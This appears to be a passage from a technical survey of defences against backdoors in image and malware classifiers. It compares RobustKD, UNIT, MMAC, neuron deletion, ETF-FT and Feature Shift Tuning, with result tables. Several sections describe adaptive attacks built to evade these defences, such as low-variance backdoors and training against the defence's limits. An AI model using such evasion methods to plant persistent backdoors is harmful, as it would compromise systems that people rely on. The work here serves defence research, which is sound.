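An attacker who knows about RobustKD could try to plant a backdoor that doesn't raise variance. Chen and colleagues trained a low-variance version of CKD as such an adaptive attack. The teacher's ASR was 90.56%, and its clean accuracy was 75.47%, a few points lower than with the standard attack. They then applied RobustKD to four students.

| Student of WRN 28-4, after RobustKD | ASR, standard CKD | ASR, low-variance CKD |
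|---|---|---|
| WRN 16-2 | 4.32% | 14.42% |
| ResNet 56 | 3.31% | 12.86% |
| WRN 28-2 | 10.94% | 19.43% |
| WRN 16-4 | 13.32% | 16.14% |

The average ASR roughly doubled, from 8.0% to 15.7%, so the adaptation helped the attacker. The hypothesis predicts this if RobustKD finds the backdoor through its excess variance. But if excess variance were the main reason the backdoor could be removed, an attack without it should probably have survived largely intact, and RobustKD still removed most of this one.

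At least two explanations are possible. The attacker's penalty may have reduced the variance only partly, leaving some excess for RobustKD to remove. Or RobustKD may work mainly through the labels and the disturbance to the features, which would also affect a low-variance backdoor. Knowing the variance of the adaptive teacher's features, which was not reported, would help decide between them.

The experiment also needs a baseline showing how well the low-variance backdoor survives ordinary distillation, because Chen and colleagues report only the result after RobustKD. Suppose the penalty had disrupted the fixed neuron values that CKD relies on, and ordinary distillation had already reduced the ASR to 40%. RobustKD would then account for a fall of about 24 points, from 40% to 15.7%, rather than the 75 points between the teacher and the students.

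An attacker could go further and include RobustKD in the attack's training, distilling a practice student with the defence in place and adjusting the teacher until that student responded to the trigger. This would optimise directly for defeating the defence, whereas low variance is only a guess at what would defeat it. The researchers did not test this attack.

### Could a defender use it?

Chen and colleagues' published algorithm relies on the ASR, which the intended defender cannot measure with only clean images. The algorithm measures the student's accuracy and ASR in every round, stops when neither changes by more than a millionth, and chooses the mask threshold that gives the highest accuracy and the lowest ASR.

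This may matter less in practice than it seems to. The researchers set m to 0.2 in their experiments, although 0.1 worked best when they compared thresholds, and they report that RobustKD removed at least 70% of the backdoor at every threshold they tried. A defender could therefore fix m and the number of rounds and hope for a similar result. But the best results are well above 70%, and without the trigger the defender couldn't tell how much of the backdoor remained in a particular student. If the researchers chose the other settings by looking at the ASR, a real defender should also expect somewhat worse results than the published ones.

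Ordinary distillation isn't a defence, so comparing RobustKD with it can't show whether RobustKD is a defender's best choice. Chen and colleagues say they improve on the state of the art, but their results include no other method for removing backdoors. An obvious rival is neural attention distillation (NAD), which they set aside because it cleans a network without making it smaller. As Dunnett and colleagues explain, NAD fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on clean images, then trains the original to match the copy's activation maps. A defender could clean the teacher this way and then distil it as usual.

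Wang and Zhao ran this procedure on CIFAR-10 against their own attack, which plants a faint trigger by fine-tuning a clean teacher at a very low learning rate. They also distilled clean teachers, which shows how often the trigger works on a student without a backdoor.

| Teacher | Student ASR, no defence | Student ASR, NAD first | Student ASR, clean teacher | Student accuracy, no defence | Student accuracy, NAD first |
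|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 97.51% | 3.34% | 3.73% | 89.79% | 85.73% |
| VGG-16 | 99.30% | 3.23% | 3.44% | 88.90% | 86.28% |
| RegNet-Y | 96.63% | 9.80% | 11.92% | 89.28% | 83.86% |

Cleaning the teacher first with NAD, which includes no variance penalty, brought the ASR down to the level of a student that never had a backdoor. It also made the teachers much less accurate. The ResNet-34 teacher fell from 87.97% to 70.67%, although its student recovered to 85.73%, probably because it also learned from the true labels. The students lost 2.6 to 5.4 points of accuracy, compared with an average of 2.5 for RobustKD. This somewhat supports the worry that cleaning the teacher first makes the student less accurate, but the two papers use different attacks, datasets and networks. Wang and Zhao consider their own backdoor fragile and expect other distillation attacks to resist NAD better,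 so NAD might do worse against CKD and LBA.

*Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* proposes ABD, another defence for distilling from a suspect teacher. ABD is an addition to distillation methods that use synthetic images because the original training data are unavailable. Chen and colleagues did not compare RobustKD with ABD.

RobustKD has two further limits. The researchers acknowledge that it works for feature-based distillation but not for students that learn only from the teacher's class probabilities or from the relations between examples. They suggest combining their loss with the losses of those methods but did not test this. The defender's own images must also be clean. *How to Backdoor the Knowledge Distillation* (2025) presents an attack that gives the student a backdoor even when the teacher has none.

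Nobody appears to have published a replication of RobustKD, or a later comparison that includes it, in 2025 or 2026. Lee and colleagues tested their attack against fine-tuning, pruning and several other defences, and Wang and Zhao tested theirs against NAD and a detection method, but neither team included RobustKD. *BeDKD* (2025), a distillation-based defence for text classifiers, claims that methods using only clean data generally leave part of the backdoor in place, so it also uses a few poisoned examples. RobustKD's low ASRs seem to contradict this claim for images, at least against CKD and LBA. Chen and colleagues have released their code, so another team could repeat the experiments and measure the variance before and after the mask.

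## Does limiting each neuron's activation range remove backdoors?

RobustKD penalises all the variation in a feature map, although the trigger may account for little of it. Several related defences work on one neuron at a time and change only its unusual values. Some cap the neuron's output, while others delete the neuron or move its values back to their normal range. These changes usually lower variance too, but they mostly reduce the variance that the trigger adds.

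The detector neuron from the mixture calculation shows the difference. Its output has a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and the trigger raises the output by 10. The last column divides this shift by the neuron's standard deviation on clean images.

| Treatment of the neuron | Variance, clean images | Variance, triggered images | Variance, 10% triggered | Trigger shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
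| None | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Output halved | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Ceiling four standard deviations above the clean mean | about 1 | 0 | 2.3 | 4 |
| Neuron deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Triggered values moved down by 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Halving the output and adding the ceiling remove about the same amount of variance from the mixed sample, but only the ceiling makes the trigger stand out less. Moving the triggered values down removes the trigger's effect without changing the variance of either group. If these defences work, it is probably because they reduce the shift the trigger causes, and the lower variance is a by-product.

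### How UNIT sets a limit for each neuron

*UNIT* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) first compared activations in 11 backdoored ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10. In the twelfth layer of each network, the researchers picked the 1% of neurons that mattered most for its output on triggered images. Those neurons had much higher values on triggered images than on clean ones, whereas in a clean network the values for the two kinds of image overlapped. Because the researchers chose the neurons for their importance to triggered images, the comparison shows that such neurons exist but not how common they are.

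The defender can't make this selection without triggered images, so UNIT limits every neuron's activation. It uses 5% of the training images, all clean (2,500 for CIFAR-10). It sets the limits with four fifths of them and checks accuracy with the rest.

1. Each neuron's limit σₖ starts at the neuron's mean on clean images plus four standard deviations, the same height as the cap in the two-feature network.
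2. Gradient descent adjusts the limits, but not the network's weights, to reduce the loss L = cross-entropy + α Σₖ |σₖ|. The first term favours correct labels and the second favours low limits.
3. After each step, the defender measures accuracy on the held-out images. If it has dropped by more than 2 percentage points, α is halved, and otherwise it doubles.
4. After about 50 steps, the defender keeps the limits with the smallest sum among those that stayed within the 2-point allowance.
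5. When the network is in use, any activation above its neuron's limit becomes equal to the limit.

When accuracy drops too far, the search therefore continues with a weaker penalty at the next step, so the limits can rise again.

The starting limits adapt to a neuron's scale, but the penalty does not, a weakness that UNIT shares with raw variance.

### Results against 14 attacks

Cheng and colleagues tested UNIT on CIFAR-10 against 14 attacks, each with a poisoning rate of 10%. The table shows the averages for UNIT and four of the seven defenses they compared it with, all of which had the same amount of clean data. Fine-pruning removes dormant neurons and then fine-tunes the network. SEAM first trains the network on random labels to make it forget, then trains it on the correct labels.

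| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.26% | 98.39% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 90.57% | 28.37% |
| Fine-pruning | 89.67% | 20.22% |
| NAD | 90.85% | 12.92% |
| SEAM | 91.48% | 8.08% |
| UNIT | 91.77% | 3.20% |

UNIT did worst against Adap-Blend, an attack that trains the network to keep the features of triggered images close to those of clean ones. UNIT still lowered the ASR from 82.80% to 15.03%, further than any rival did. At least one rival did slightly better against BadNets and three other attacks.

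The poisoning rate made little difference to UNIT, as one would expect from limits that depend only on clean images. With the BadNets trigger, UNIT left an ASR of 0.85% at a poisoning rate of 1%, and 1.44% at 0.1%. Fine-pruning left 99.84% at the 0.1% rate.

Backdoored networks lost an average of 2.5 points of clean accuracy, slightly more than the 2-point allowance. A defender who doesn't know whether a network has a backdoor may also apply UNIT to a clean one, and six clean networks lost between 0.32 and 2.83 points. The accuracy check is fairly coarse, because 2 points on 500 held-out images is ten images. With 50 clean images in total, the average ASR was 8.41% and clean accuracy was 87.57%, but Adap-Blend's ASR was still 58.57%. If the researchers still held out a fifth of the images, they had ten for the check, and one more error would have exceeded the allowance.

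They also acknowledge that UNIT falls short against two newer clean-label attacks, NARCISSUS and COMBAT, possibly because the triggered activations differ very little from clean ones. They do not report recovery accuracy.

### Why one limit for all neurons fails

The simplest version of this defence places every neuron's limit the same number of standard deviations above its mean activation. Cheng and colleagues tried this against DFST, an attack that uses a sunshine effect as its trigger. With limits 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, clean accuracy was 90% and the ASR was about 20%. Lowering the limits to 1.5 standard deviations reduced the ASR to 4%, but accuracy fell to about 40%. UNIT reached the same ASR with an accuracy of 91.6%.

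This is evidence against shrinking activations indiscriminately. A limit at 1.5 standard deviations cuts about 7% of a neuron's activations if they follow a bell curve, and it applies to every neuron in every layer, including those that separate the classes. However, UNIT's limits also benefit from training on correct labels, which the uniform limits don't use. Testing limits trained on the labels without the penalty would show how much of the improvement comes from the labels alone. The comparison also covers only one attack.

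A fixed activation range does not by itself protect a network from backdoors. Cheng and colleagues trained BadNets networks with other activation functions, including the sigmoid, whose output lies between 0 and 1, and tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. The backdoors still had ASRs of 99.80% and 99.98%. UNIT reduced these to 5.31% and 6.03%, so protection depended on how closely the limits fitted the clean activations.

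Two further experiments used six of the attacks. In the first, the researchers set activations above the limit to zero instead of reducing them to the limit. The average ASR was 15.2%, compared with 5.6% for UNIT on the same six attacks. (The paper compares the 15.2% with 3.20%, which is UNIT's average over all 14 attacks.) Zeroing probably does more damage to neurons that serve both the trigger and the normal task, because it completely removes high activations on clean images.

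The second experiment limited only two layers at a time. The average ASR was 52.8% with limits on the first two layers and 18.6% with limits on the last two. Limiting either pair was enough against BadNets, but against Adap-Blend, the model still classified more than half of triggered images as the target class in both cases. RobustKD also worked reliably only when its mask covered all the distillation layers.

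### Triggers that cause no large activations

*Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (2023) partially explains why clipping works. Let f be the score of the target class minus the score of the true class. If the network classifies a clean image correctly with a margin of at least τ, f is below −τ. For the attack to succeed by the same margin, the trigger has to raise f above τ, an increase of more than 2τ. A small trigger can do this only if f is very sensitive to changes in the trigger's direction. Clipping can reduce that sensitivity because a neuron at its ceiling no longer responds to small changes, but the trigger has to drive some neurons to their ceilings first.

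Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, tested a chessboard trigger that changes each pixel by at most 3 on a scale of 255 and raises activations only slightly above those of clean images. Their method, MMAC, uses 50 clean images to learn activation limits that keep the class scores on those images close to their original values and lower the largest margin that any input can produce. On CIFAR-10, MMAC reduced the ASR of a BadNets patch from 99.41% to 2.21%. For the chessboard, the average ASR fell from 99.26% to 26.19%, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some networks must have kept much of their backdoor. An earlier method by the same team, from *MM-BD* (2022), makes the limits as small as clean accuracy allows, and it left the chessboard with an ASR of 81.77%. The chessboard was not among the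 14 attacks used to test UNIT.

Wang and colleagues did much better by using MMAC to detect triggers. They ran each image through the original and the clipped network and flagged it if its margin shrank by an unusually large amount. For flagged images, they took the clipped network's answer but ruled out the class the original network had chosen. The chessboard trigger's ASR fell to 0.45%. Even a small effect on a neuron's range can therefore reveal a trigger that clipping alone doesn't stop.

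These methods need trusted clean images. *PAD-FT* (2024) tries to avoid this by learning its activation limits from the available images it selects as clean. *BadActs* (2024) corrects the activations of individual neurons in text models.

### Attackers who know about the limits

Cheng and colleagues tested UNIT against three adaptive attacks, all with BadNets-style triggers on CIFAR-10. The first added a penalty on the squared difference between an image's activations with and without the trigger. The second trained the backdoor to work only on images from one class, so that it would rely on that class's normal features. The third trained the network to ignore noisy copies of the trigger, which was intended to make it use neurons that recognise complex patterns. After UNIT, the ASR was at most 1.07% for the first attack, 4.40% for the second and 1.06% for the third.

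The first attack is the closest to variance reduction, and at its strongest setting the penalty fell by almost 99%, from 0.1108 to 0.0015. But scaling all the features down to about 12% of their size would lower the penalty just as much, and UNIT's limits would shrink with them. The experiment would have been more informative if the researchers had measured the difference in units of each neuron's clean standard deviation.

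None of the three attacks included UNIT's limits in the training. Wang and colleagues tested an attack that did include MMAC's limits. The attacker repeatedly calculates the limits, then trains the backdoor with them in place and adds a penalty when triggered images produce activations that exceed them. At the strongest setting, the ASR after MMAC was 53.08%. But the network's clean accuracy had fallen to 77.77% before any defence, compared with about 91% for an ordinary network, so a customer might well reject it. At a weaker setting, which left accuracy at 88.68%, the ASR after MMAC was 15.76%. The method that compares the two networks kept the ASR at or below 5.57% at every setting.

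### Finding backdoor neurons by the shape of their distribution

A defender can also look for the backdoor neurons and delete them instead of limiting every neuron. Cheng, Xu and Liu (2020) chose which neurons to delete by their peak activation. When Zheng and colleagues tested this rule on CIFAR-10, the ASR stayed above 88% in six of seven attack settings. A high peak activation is therefore a poor guide on its own, because normal neurons can have high peaks too.

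Zheng and colleagues proposed two other rules. The first is for a defender who has the poisoned training data, in which a backdoor neuron's values before the ReLU have a lopsided or two-peaked distribution instead of the usual bell curve. The defender standardises each neuron's values to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then calculates their differential entropy:

h = −∫ p(z) ln p(z) dz

Here p is the probability density of the standardised values z. Among all distributions with a variance of 1, the bell curve has the highest entropy, about 1.42. For the detector neuron with a trigger shift of 10, the entropy is about 0.59 if 10% of the images are triggered and 1.13 if 1% are. The defender deletes neurons whose entropy is unusually low for their layer. On CIFAR-10, the default cutoff is three standard deviations below the layer's average.

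Standardising gives every neuron the same variance before the comparison, so the test depends on the shape of the distribution. A high-variance neuron whose activations follow a bell curve would pass, while a low-variance neuron whose activations form two separate peaks would fail. The method therefore relies on the mixture of activations that raises a backdoor neuron's variance, but does not use the amount of variance.

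The second rule needs only clean images. It deletes neurons whose stored batch normalisation mean and variance have an unusually large Kullback–Leibler divergence from the values computed on those images. Both excess variance and a shifted mean contribute to this divergence.

| Defence on CIFAR-10, average of seven attack settings | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 92.5% | 40.8% |
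| Deletion by entropy | 93.8% | 2.5% |
| Deletion by stored statistics | 93.9% | 3.2% |

Both rules lowered accuracy by less than half a point. The second took 0.39 seconds, and ten clean images were enough against three of the attacks. Results were weakest against Refool, which uses a reflection as its trigger. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the ASR was still 17.07% after deletion by entropy and 23.79% after deletion by stored statistics. The researchers suggest that the clean and triggered values lie closer together under this attack.

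These averages are not directly comparable with UNIT's. For example, plain fine-tuning left an ASR of 90.27% for a blended trigger here, but 7.30% in the UNIT study, which fine-tuned on five times as many clean images.

### Moving activations back to normal

Deleting a neuron also destroys whatever it contributes to the normal task. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, keep the neuron and undo the shift. The defender first searches for small changes that push clean images from one class into another. If the change needed for some class is unusually small, the defender takes it as an estimate of the trigger and adds it to clean images. Each neuron's value z is then transformed:

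h(z) = max(min((z − μ)/σ, ω), v)

μ and σ shift and rescale the values, while ω and v limit them from above and below. The defender chooses all four so that the histogram of transformed values on triggered images matches that of the original values on clean images. In the experiments, the researchers seem to have adjusted only the means and standard deviations in the batch normalisation layers, which are fewer than 10,000 numbers in a network with about 11 million weights.

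The original network classifies each image first. If it predicts the suspected target class, the corrected copy classifies the image again, and the copy's prediction replaces the first. The defender keeps the original network's prediction for all other images. If the search finds no trigger, the defender uses the original network unchanged, so a clean network that passes the search loses no accuracy, unlike with UNIT.

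| Attack on CIFAR-10 | ASR before | ASR after | Recovery accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 95.73% | 1.39% | 88.35% |
| Chessboard | 96.85% | 1.27% | 87.87% |
| Blended picture | 97.31% | 12.83% | 62.52% |
| SIG (wave pattern) | 99.91% | 1.58% | 33.57% |

The chessboard trigger was hard for the clipping methods, but here it was no harder than the patch, even though this version was slightly fainter. With an estimated trigger, the defender can correct small shifts in many neurons that a ceiling on activations would miss. For SIG, the ASR is low, but nearly two thirds of the triggered images were still misclassified into classes other than the target.

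The method also harms the target class more than overall accuracy shows. In the BadNets experiments, it misidentified 13.9% of clean target-class images as triggered, although overall accuracy fell only from 91.22% to 90.32%. For another trigger, it misidentified 19.8%.

Li and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified network with two classes and bell-shaped data, the share of triggered images that get their true label rises steadily as the correction closes the gap between the two distributions. The gap combines a difference in means with a difference in spread, so the theorem doesn't show which matters more. But if the trigger leaves the spread unchanged, the correction changes only the mean, and the backdoor weakens without any reduction in variance.

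The researchers tested their method against one existing attack that trains the network to keep the two distributions close, and it reduced the attack success rate from 99.78% to 0.72%. An attack that disrupts the search for the trigger might be more dangerous, because the method can't correct the network without a usable estimate of the trigger.

### Batch statistics in malware classifiers

*PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) uses activation statistics to look for backdoors in classifiers that label programs as malicious or harmless. The attacker's trigger makes malware look harmless. The defender trains a new network from scratch on a small clean dataset, with an extra loss that makes the means and variances of its layers match those of the suspect network. The defender treats the parameters with the largest gradients during this training as the likely location of the backdoor. The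 defender then adds noise to the suspect network's weights and fine-tunes it, reversing the updates to those parameters in every second iteration.

Here the defender has a new network copy variance rather than reduce it, hoping to expose the backdoor. Whether this works depends on which statistics the new network copies. The paper's explanation refers to stored statistics, which may contain traces of triggered examples. Its equation instead compares the two networks on the same current batch, which contains no triggered examples if it is clean.

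PBP's main results are weaker than the ASR of "almost 0%" stated in the abstract. Its ASR was between 15.44% and 17.83% on EMBER, a set of Windows programs, and between 0.89% and 13.26% on AndroZoo, a set of Android apps. Plain fine-tuning did much worse, leaving an ASR of at least 81% on both. PBP reduced accuracy on EMBER from about 99% to 96.5%, so errors more than tripled. At one poisoning rate on AndroZoo, the Feature Shift Tuning of Min and colleagues had a lower ASR than PBP (0.01% against 4.73%) and higher accuracy (98.55% against 96.64%), but it failed at the two lowest rates.

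### From ten classes to a thousand

The 2025 re-evaluation by Abad and colleagues did not include UNIT, MMAC, the two deletion rules or the correction method, but it did include NAD, which several of these studies used for comparison. NAD gave the best overall results on CIFAR-100, with an average ASR of about 25% on most architectures, but it severely reduced clean accuracy on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. Only Metasift combined a low ASR with high accuracy on ImageNet, and it works on the data before training, so it can't help someone who has only a trained network.

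The image experiments with the methods in this section used at most 200 classes, and there is reason to expect activation limits to cause problems with more. Suppose a neuron outputs a fixed value A for one class and zero for all others, and the classes are equally common. With ten classes, UNIT's starting limit is 1.3A, which doesn't change the neuron's output. The limit falls to 0.41A with 100 classes and 0.13A with 1,000, so it would remove most of a useful signal. It reduces the output of any such neuron that activates on fewer than one image in 17.

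The starting limit suppresses a rare but useful feature just as it would a trigger. The later training can raise the limit, but only if the clean images include enough examples of the class with that feature. On CIFAR-100, UNIT lowered the two clean networks' accuracy by only 1.71 and 0.32 points, so either the training repaired most of this damage or real neurons respond less selectively than the one in the example.

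## Does reshaping the geometry of the classes remove backdoors?

Limiting activations leaves a network's final layer as the attacker trained it. Two other defences replace that layer and retrain the features that feed into it, so that each class gets a new direction in feature space. ETF-FT bases its new layer on the geometry of neural collapse, while Feature Shift Tuning trains the new layer to differ from the old one.

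### Equal directions for every class

The final layer has one weight vector for each class, and a class scores highly when an image's features point in the direction of its vector. Papyan and colleagues found that late in training these vectors and the class means settle into the same shape, a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF). The vectors in an ETF have equal lengths, and the angles between them are equal and as large as possible. With three classes, the vectors lie in a plane at 120° to one another (a cosine of −1/2), for example (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

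For K classes, the cosine is −1/(K−1). If K unit vectors all have the same pairwise cosine s, their sum has a squared length of K + K(K−1)s, which can't be negative, so s can't be lower than −1/(K−1). The angle is about 96° for ten classes and 90.6° for 100.

In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, Gu and colleagues found that their backdoored CIFAR-10 networks were less symmetric, because the target class's mean and weight vector were consistently shorter than those of the other classes. Unequal class sizes could explain some of this asymmetry. Poisoning 10% of the training images enlarges the target class from 5,000 images to about 9,500 and shrinks every other class to 4,500, whereas Papyan and colleagues used balanced datasets.

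### Replacing the final layer

ETF-FT overwrites the final layer's weights with a randomly oriented frame, freezes them and fine-tunes the rest of the network on clean images. In a layer with 512 features, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. A trigger shift that pointed towards the old target class therefore has almost no effect on the new target score at first. The network also loses its ability to classify clean images, but fine-tuning restores it. No clean image contains the trigger, so fine-tuning doesn't directly restore the trigger's effect.

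Gu and colleagues tested ETF-FT on CIFAR-10 networks with a poisoning rate of 10%. The table shows averages over ten runs on a ResNet, with 5% of the training images available as clean data. One of the attacks, TrojanNN, uses a trigger designed to activate chosen neurons in a trained network, then strengthens the link by poisoning. Neural Cleanse reconstructs the trigger and removes the neurons that respond to it.

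| Defence | Accuracy, BadNets | ASR, BadNets | Accuracy, TrojanNN | ASR, TrojanNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.95% | 95.06% | 91.17% | 99.90% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.63% | 10.03% | 91.92% | 3.12% |
| Neural Cleanse | 91.57% | 0.98% | 91.49% | 41.07% |
| NAD | 91.30% | 2.20% | 91.36% | 1.51% |
| FT-SAM | 92.23% | 2.37% | 90.78% | 8.10% |
| ETF-FT | 91.77% | 2.85% | 92.39% | 0.04% |

ETF-FT was the best of these methods against TrojanNN, but three others had a lower ASR against BadNets. Plain fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement, since it lowered the BadNets ASR by 85 points and ETF-FT lowered it by 92. The new layer helped more when clean data was scarce. With 1% of the training images, the BadNets ASR was 22.04% (standard deviation 25 points) after plain fine-tuning and 4.22% (standard deviation 2 points) after ETF-FT.

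ETF-FT's strongest result is on a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. The TrojanNN attack had an ASR of 100% on this network, and plain fine-tuning, NAD and FT-SAM all left it at 100%. ETF-FT reduced it to 10.76% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. With 5% clean data, Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR further, to 2.33%, but with 1% it left the ASR at 40.96%, compared with 10.11% for ETF-FT. Each transformer result comes from a single run, and Gu and colleagues only lightly tuned the other methods for this architecture.

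ETF-FT gave unstable results when the trigger was Gotham, an Instagram filter that blurs the whole picture and gives it a grey tone. The average ASR was 14.9%, with a standard deviation of 20.7 points. Since an ASR can't be negative, at least one run must have ended above 30%. ETF-FT also lowered accuracy from 93.66% to 85.4%. Plain fine-tuning kept accuracy at 89.84% but left an ASR of 24.5%.

The rise in accuracy against BadNets, from 88.95% to 91.77%, is probably not due to the frame, because plain fine-tuning raised accuracy almost as much. *TARE* (2026) found that such gains can depend on how the attacker trained the original network. For BadNets on the same architecture and dataset, FT-SAM lowered accuracy by 0.88 points under one learning-rate schedule and raised it by 2.45 points under another.

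### Symmetry, variance or a new direction?

Gu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and trains the backdoored network with its final layer already fixed as a frame. The backdoor had an ASR of 90.65%. They take this slightly lower rate as evidence that backdoors and neural collapse are incompatible, but it also shows that a backdoor can work very well with a perfectly symmetric final layer. ETF-FT then reduced the ASR to 2.56%. The final layer was already symmetric, so making it symmetric can't explain the drop. A better explanation is that the new frame pointed in different directions, which forced the network to relearn its features.

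Rotating all the features and the frame together changes their directions but leaves the total variance, the within-class variance and NC1 the same.

There is also little reason to think that ETF-FT worked by restoring a lower variance. Gu and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10, where the backdoor had not clearly raised NC1, and they don't report NC1 after the defence. The paper's appendix contains only a test with unbalanced clean data. Fine-tuning may have made the features more compact, but the results don't show that it did, or that greater compactness lowered the ASR.

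The defence didn't need a strongly collapsed network to work. When the backdoored network was trained for 120 epochs instead of 350, ETF-FT reduced the BadNets ASR to 0.86% rather than 2.85%.

The frame may not be necessary. Papyan and colleagues' formula builds it from K perpendicular vectors of length 1 by subtracting their average from each and rescaling. Subtracting the same vector from every class's weights changes all the scores for an image by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities don't change. Perpendicular vectors of equal length therefore classify images just as a frame does, apart from the scale of the scores. Ten random vectors with 512 entries are nearly perpendicular and equal in length, so an ordinary random final layer works almost like a frame.

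This makes FE-tuning, in which Min and colleagues froze a random final layer and retrained the features behind it, almost a test of ETF-FT. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, at a poisoning rate of 5%, FE-tuning left an ASR of 3.70% and an accuracy of 91.54%. ETF-FT left 2.85% and 91.77%, although it used more clean images and a slightly different ResNet. Accuracy fell by about 2.5 points with FE-tuning and rose by 2.8 with ETF-FT, mainly because the two studies started from networks of different quality.

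FE-tuning did much worse on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. After tuning, the ASR averaged 43.87% over 16 attack settings, and it was 96.10% for a blended trigger at a 5% poisoning rate. Gu and colleagues didn't test ETF-FT on GTSRB or at poisoning rates below 10%. The methods are similar, which suggests that ETF-FT could fail there too.

### Moving features away from the old classifier

Min and colleagues designed Feature Shift Tuning (2023) for low poisoning rates, at which triggered images seem to mix with the target class instead of forming their own cluster. Retraining only the final layer reduced the ASR below 5% for all four attacks at poisoning rates of 10% and above, but had almost no effect at 1% and 0.5%, which is consistent with this mixing. A new final layer can separate two clusters, but if the triggered images share the target class's features, any layer that recognises the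 class will tend to accept them too.

The features therefore have to change, but a defender without the trigger can't tell which features it uses. Min and colleagues use the weights of the old final layer as a substitute, because these show which features the backdoored network relied on. Feature Shift Tuning starts with a random final layer and trains the whole network to minimise

L = cross-entropy + α⟨w, w₀⟩, with the length of w fixed at the length of w₀

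Here w contains all the weights of the new final layer and w₀ those of the old one. The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ multiplies each new weight by the corresponding old weight and adds up the results. It is large when the two layers are similar, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they point in opposite directions. The cross-entropy keeps the clean images correctly classified, so the features have to adapt to the new weights. If the length of w were not fixed, training could keep reducing the loss by making w longer in the direction opposite to w₀.

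The table shows averages over several attacks at poisoning rates of 5% and below. Swin is a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.81% | 0.52% | 94.06% | 93.07% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 82.13% | 0.41% | 97.40% | 96.17% |
| CIFAR-100, Swin | 87.40% | 0.34% | 85.44% | 80.01% |
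| Tiny ImageNet, Swin | 95.41% | 0.19% | 85.22% | 79.67% |

The ASR was very low on all four datasets, but the transformers lost more than five points of accuracy. The training penalty seems to matter most on the smaller networks. Training the whole network from a random final layer without the penalty left an average ASR of 43.90% on CIFAR-10, even with more epochs, and 67.04% on GTSRB. On the transformers, the same procedure left an ASR of only 0.38% for CIFAR-100 and 1.90% for Tiny ImageNet, so nearly all the benefit for transformers came from replacing the layer and retraining.

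Varying α gives further evidence that the penalty itself weakens the backdoor. When Min and colleagues raised α from 0 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the ASR of BadNets and a blended trigger dropped below 5%. At higher values, the ASR stayed below 4% and accuracy fell by less than 1.5 points.

Feature Shift Tuning also worked against an attack that trains the network to make clean and triggered features as similar as possible, which should leave little excess variance for a defence to find. The ASR after tuning was at most 0.73% in six settings. The architecture made more difference. VGG-19 ends in several linear layers, and penalising only the last one failed to remove the backdoors. Penalising all of them gave an average ASR of 6.18%.

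### A less favourable retest

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results for Feature Shift Tuning. The test used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the original value of α, a 10% poisoning rate, and 5% of the training images as clean data.

| Attack | ASR after Feature Shift Tuning | ASR after FT-SAM |
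|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00% | 2.78% |
| Trojan | 80.29% | 2.06% |
| Blend | 36.19% | 4.50% |
| WaNet | 2.23% | 1.28% |
| IAB | 0.98% | 1.01% |
| Lira | 19.88% | 0.50% |
| Average | 39.93% | 2.02% |

Min and colleagues had reported an ASR of 0.01% for BadNets at the same poisoning rate. One difference is that the retest used a picture of a sunflower as the trigger, while the original used a chequered patch. The sunflower backdoor may have been unusually persistent, as its ASR was also 100% after fine-pruning. A different α might have worked better, but a defender could not have known this. Even a low ASR may not last, as Min and colleagues later found that networks cleaned with Feature Shift Tuning can quickly relearn the backdoor.

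Iwahana and colleagues propose a defence that targets the trigger shift more directly. For each class, they calculate the smallest single change to the last-layer features that would move every available clean image into that class. The class that needs an unusually small change is the suspected target. In the BadNets network for CIFAR-10, the change for the target class was 2.35 standard deviations smaller than the average over all classes, and the next smallest was only 0.44 below. They then fine-tune the network to give clean images their correct labels both with and without this change, which trains it to tolerate the shift whether or not its features become less variable. The average ASR over the same six attacks fell from 99.71% to 2.43%, and accuracy fell from 93.73% to 92.24%.

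### Moving features and compressing them

The two-feature network, in which c separates the classes and b detects the trigger, shows how moving features differs from compressing them. Suppose one defender halves the noise in both features but leaves the class means and the trigger shift unchanged. Another flips the signs of both final weights, so that the score changes from b − c to c − b, and retrains c to have the opposite sign. Clean images don't activate b, so the retraining leaves it unchanged.

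| Version | Within-class variance, clean images | Typical score without trigger | Typical score with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.26 | −2 | 4 |
| Compressed | 0.065 | −2 | 4 |
| Moved | 0.26 | −2 | −8 |

Compressing the features removes three quarters of the within-class variance but doesn't stop the attack. Moving the features does stop it, even though the variance stays the same, because the trigger then lowers the target class's score.

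Moving features can also fail to remove a backdoor. If one neuron computes b − c and carries both the class signal and the trigger, reversing its sign and its final weight leaves every score unchanged, including the triggered image's score of 4. To remove the backdoor, the network has to relearn how it computes the feature so that the trigger no longer affects it in the same way. Feature Shift Tuning may do this when it works at low poisoning rates. In Min and colleagues' plots, triggered images that had been mixed with the target class formed a separate group after tuning.

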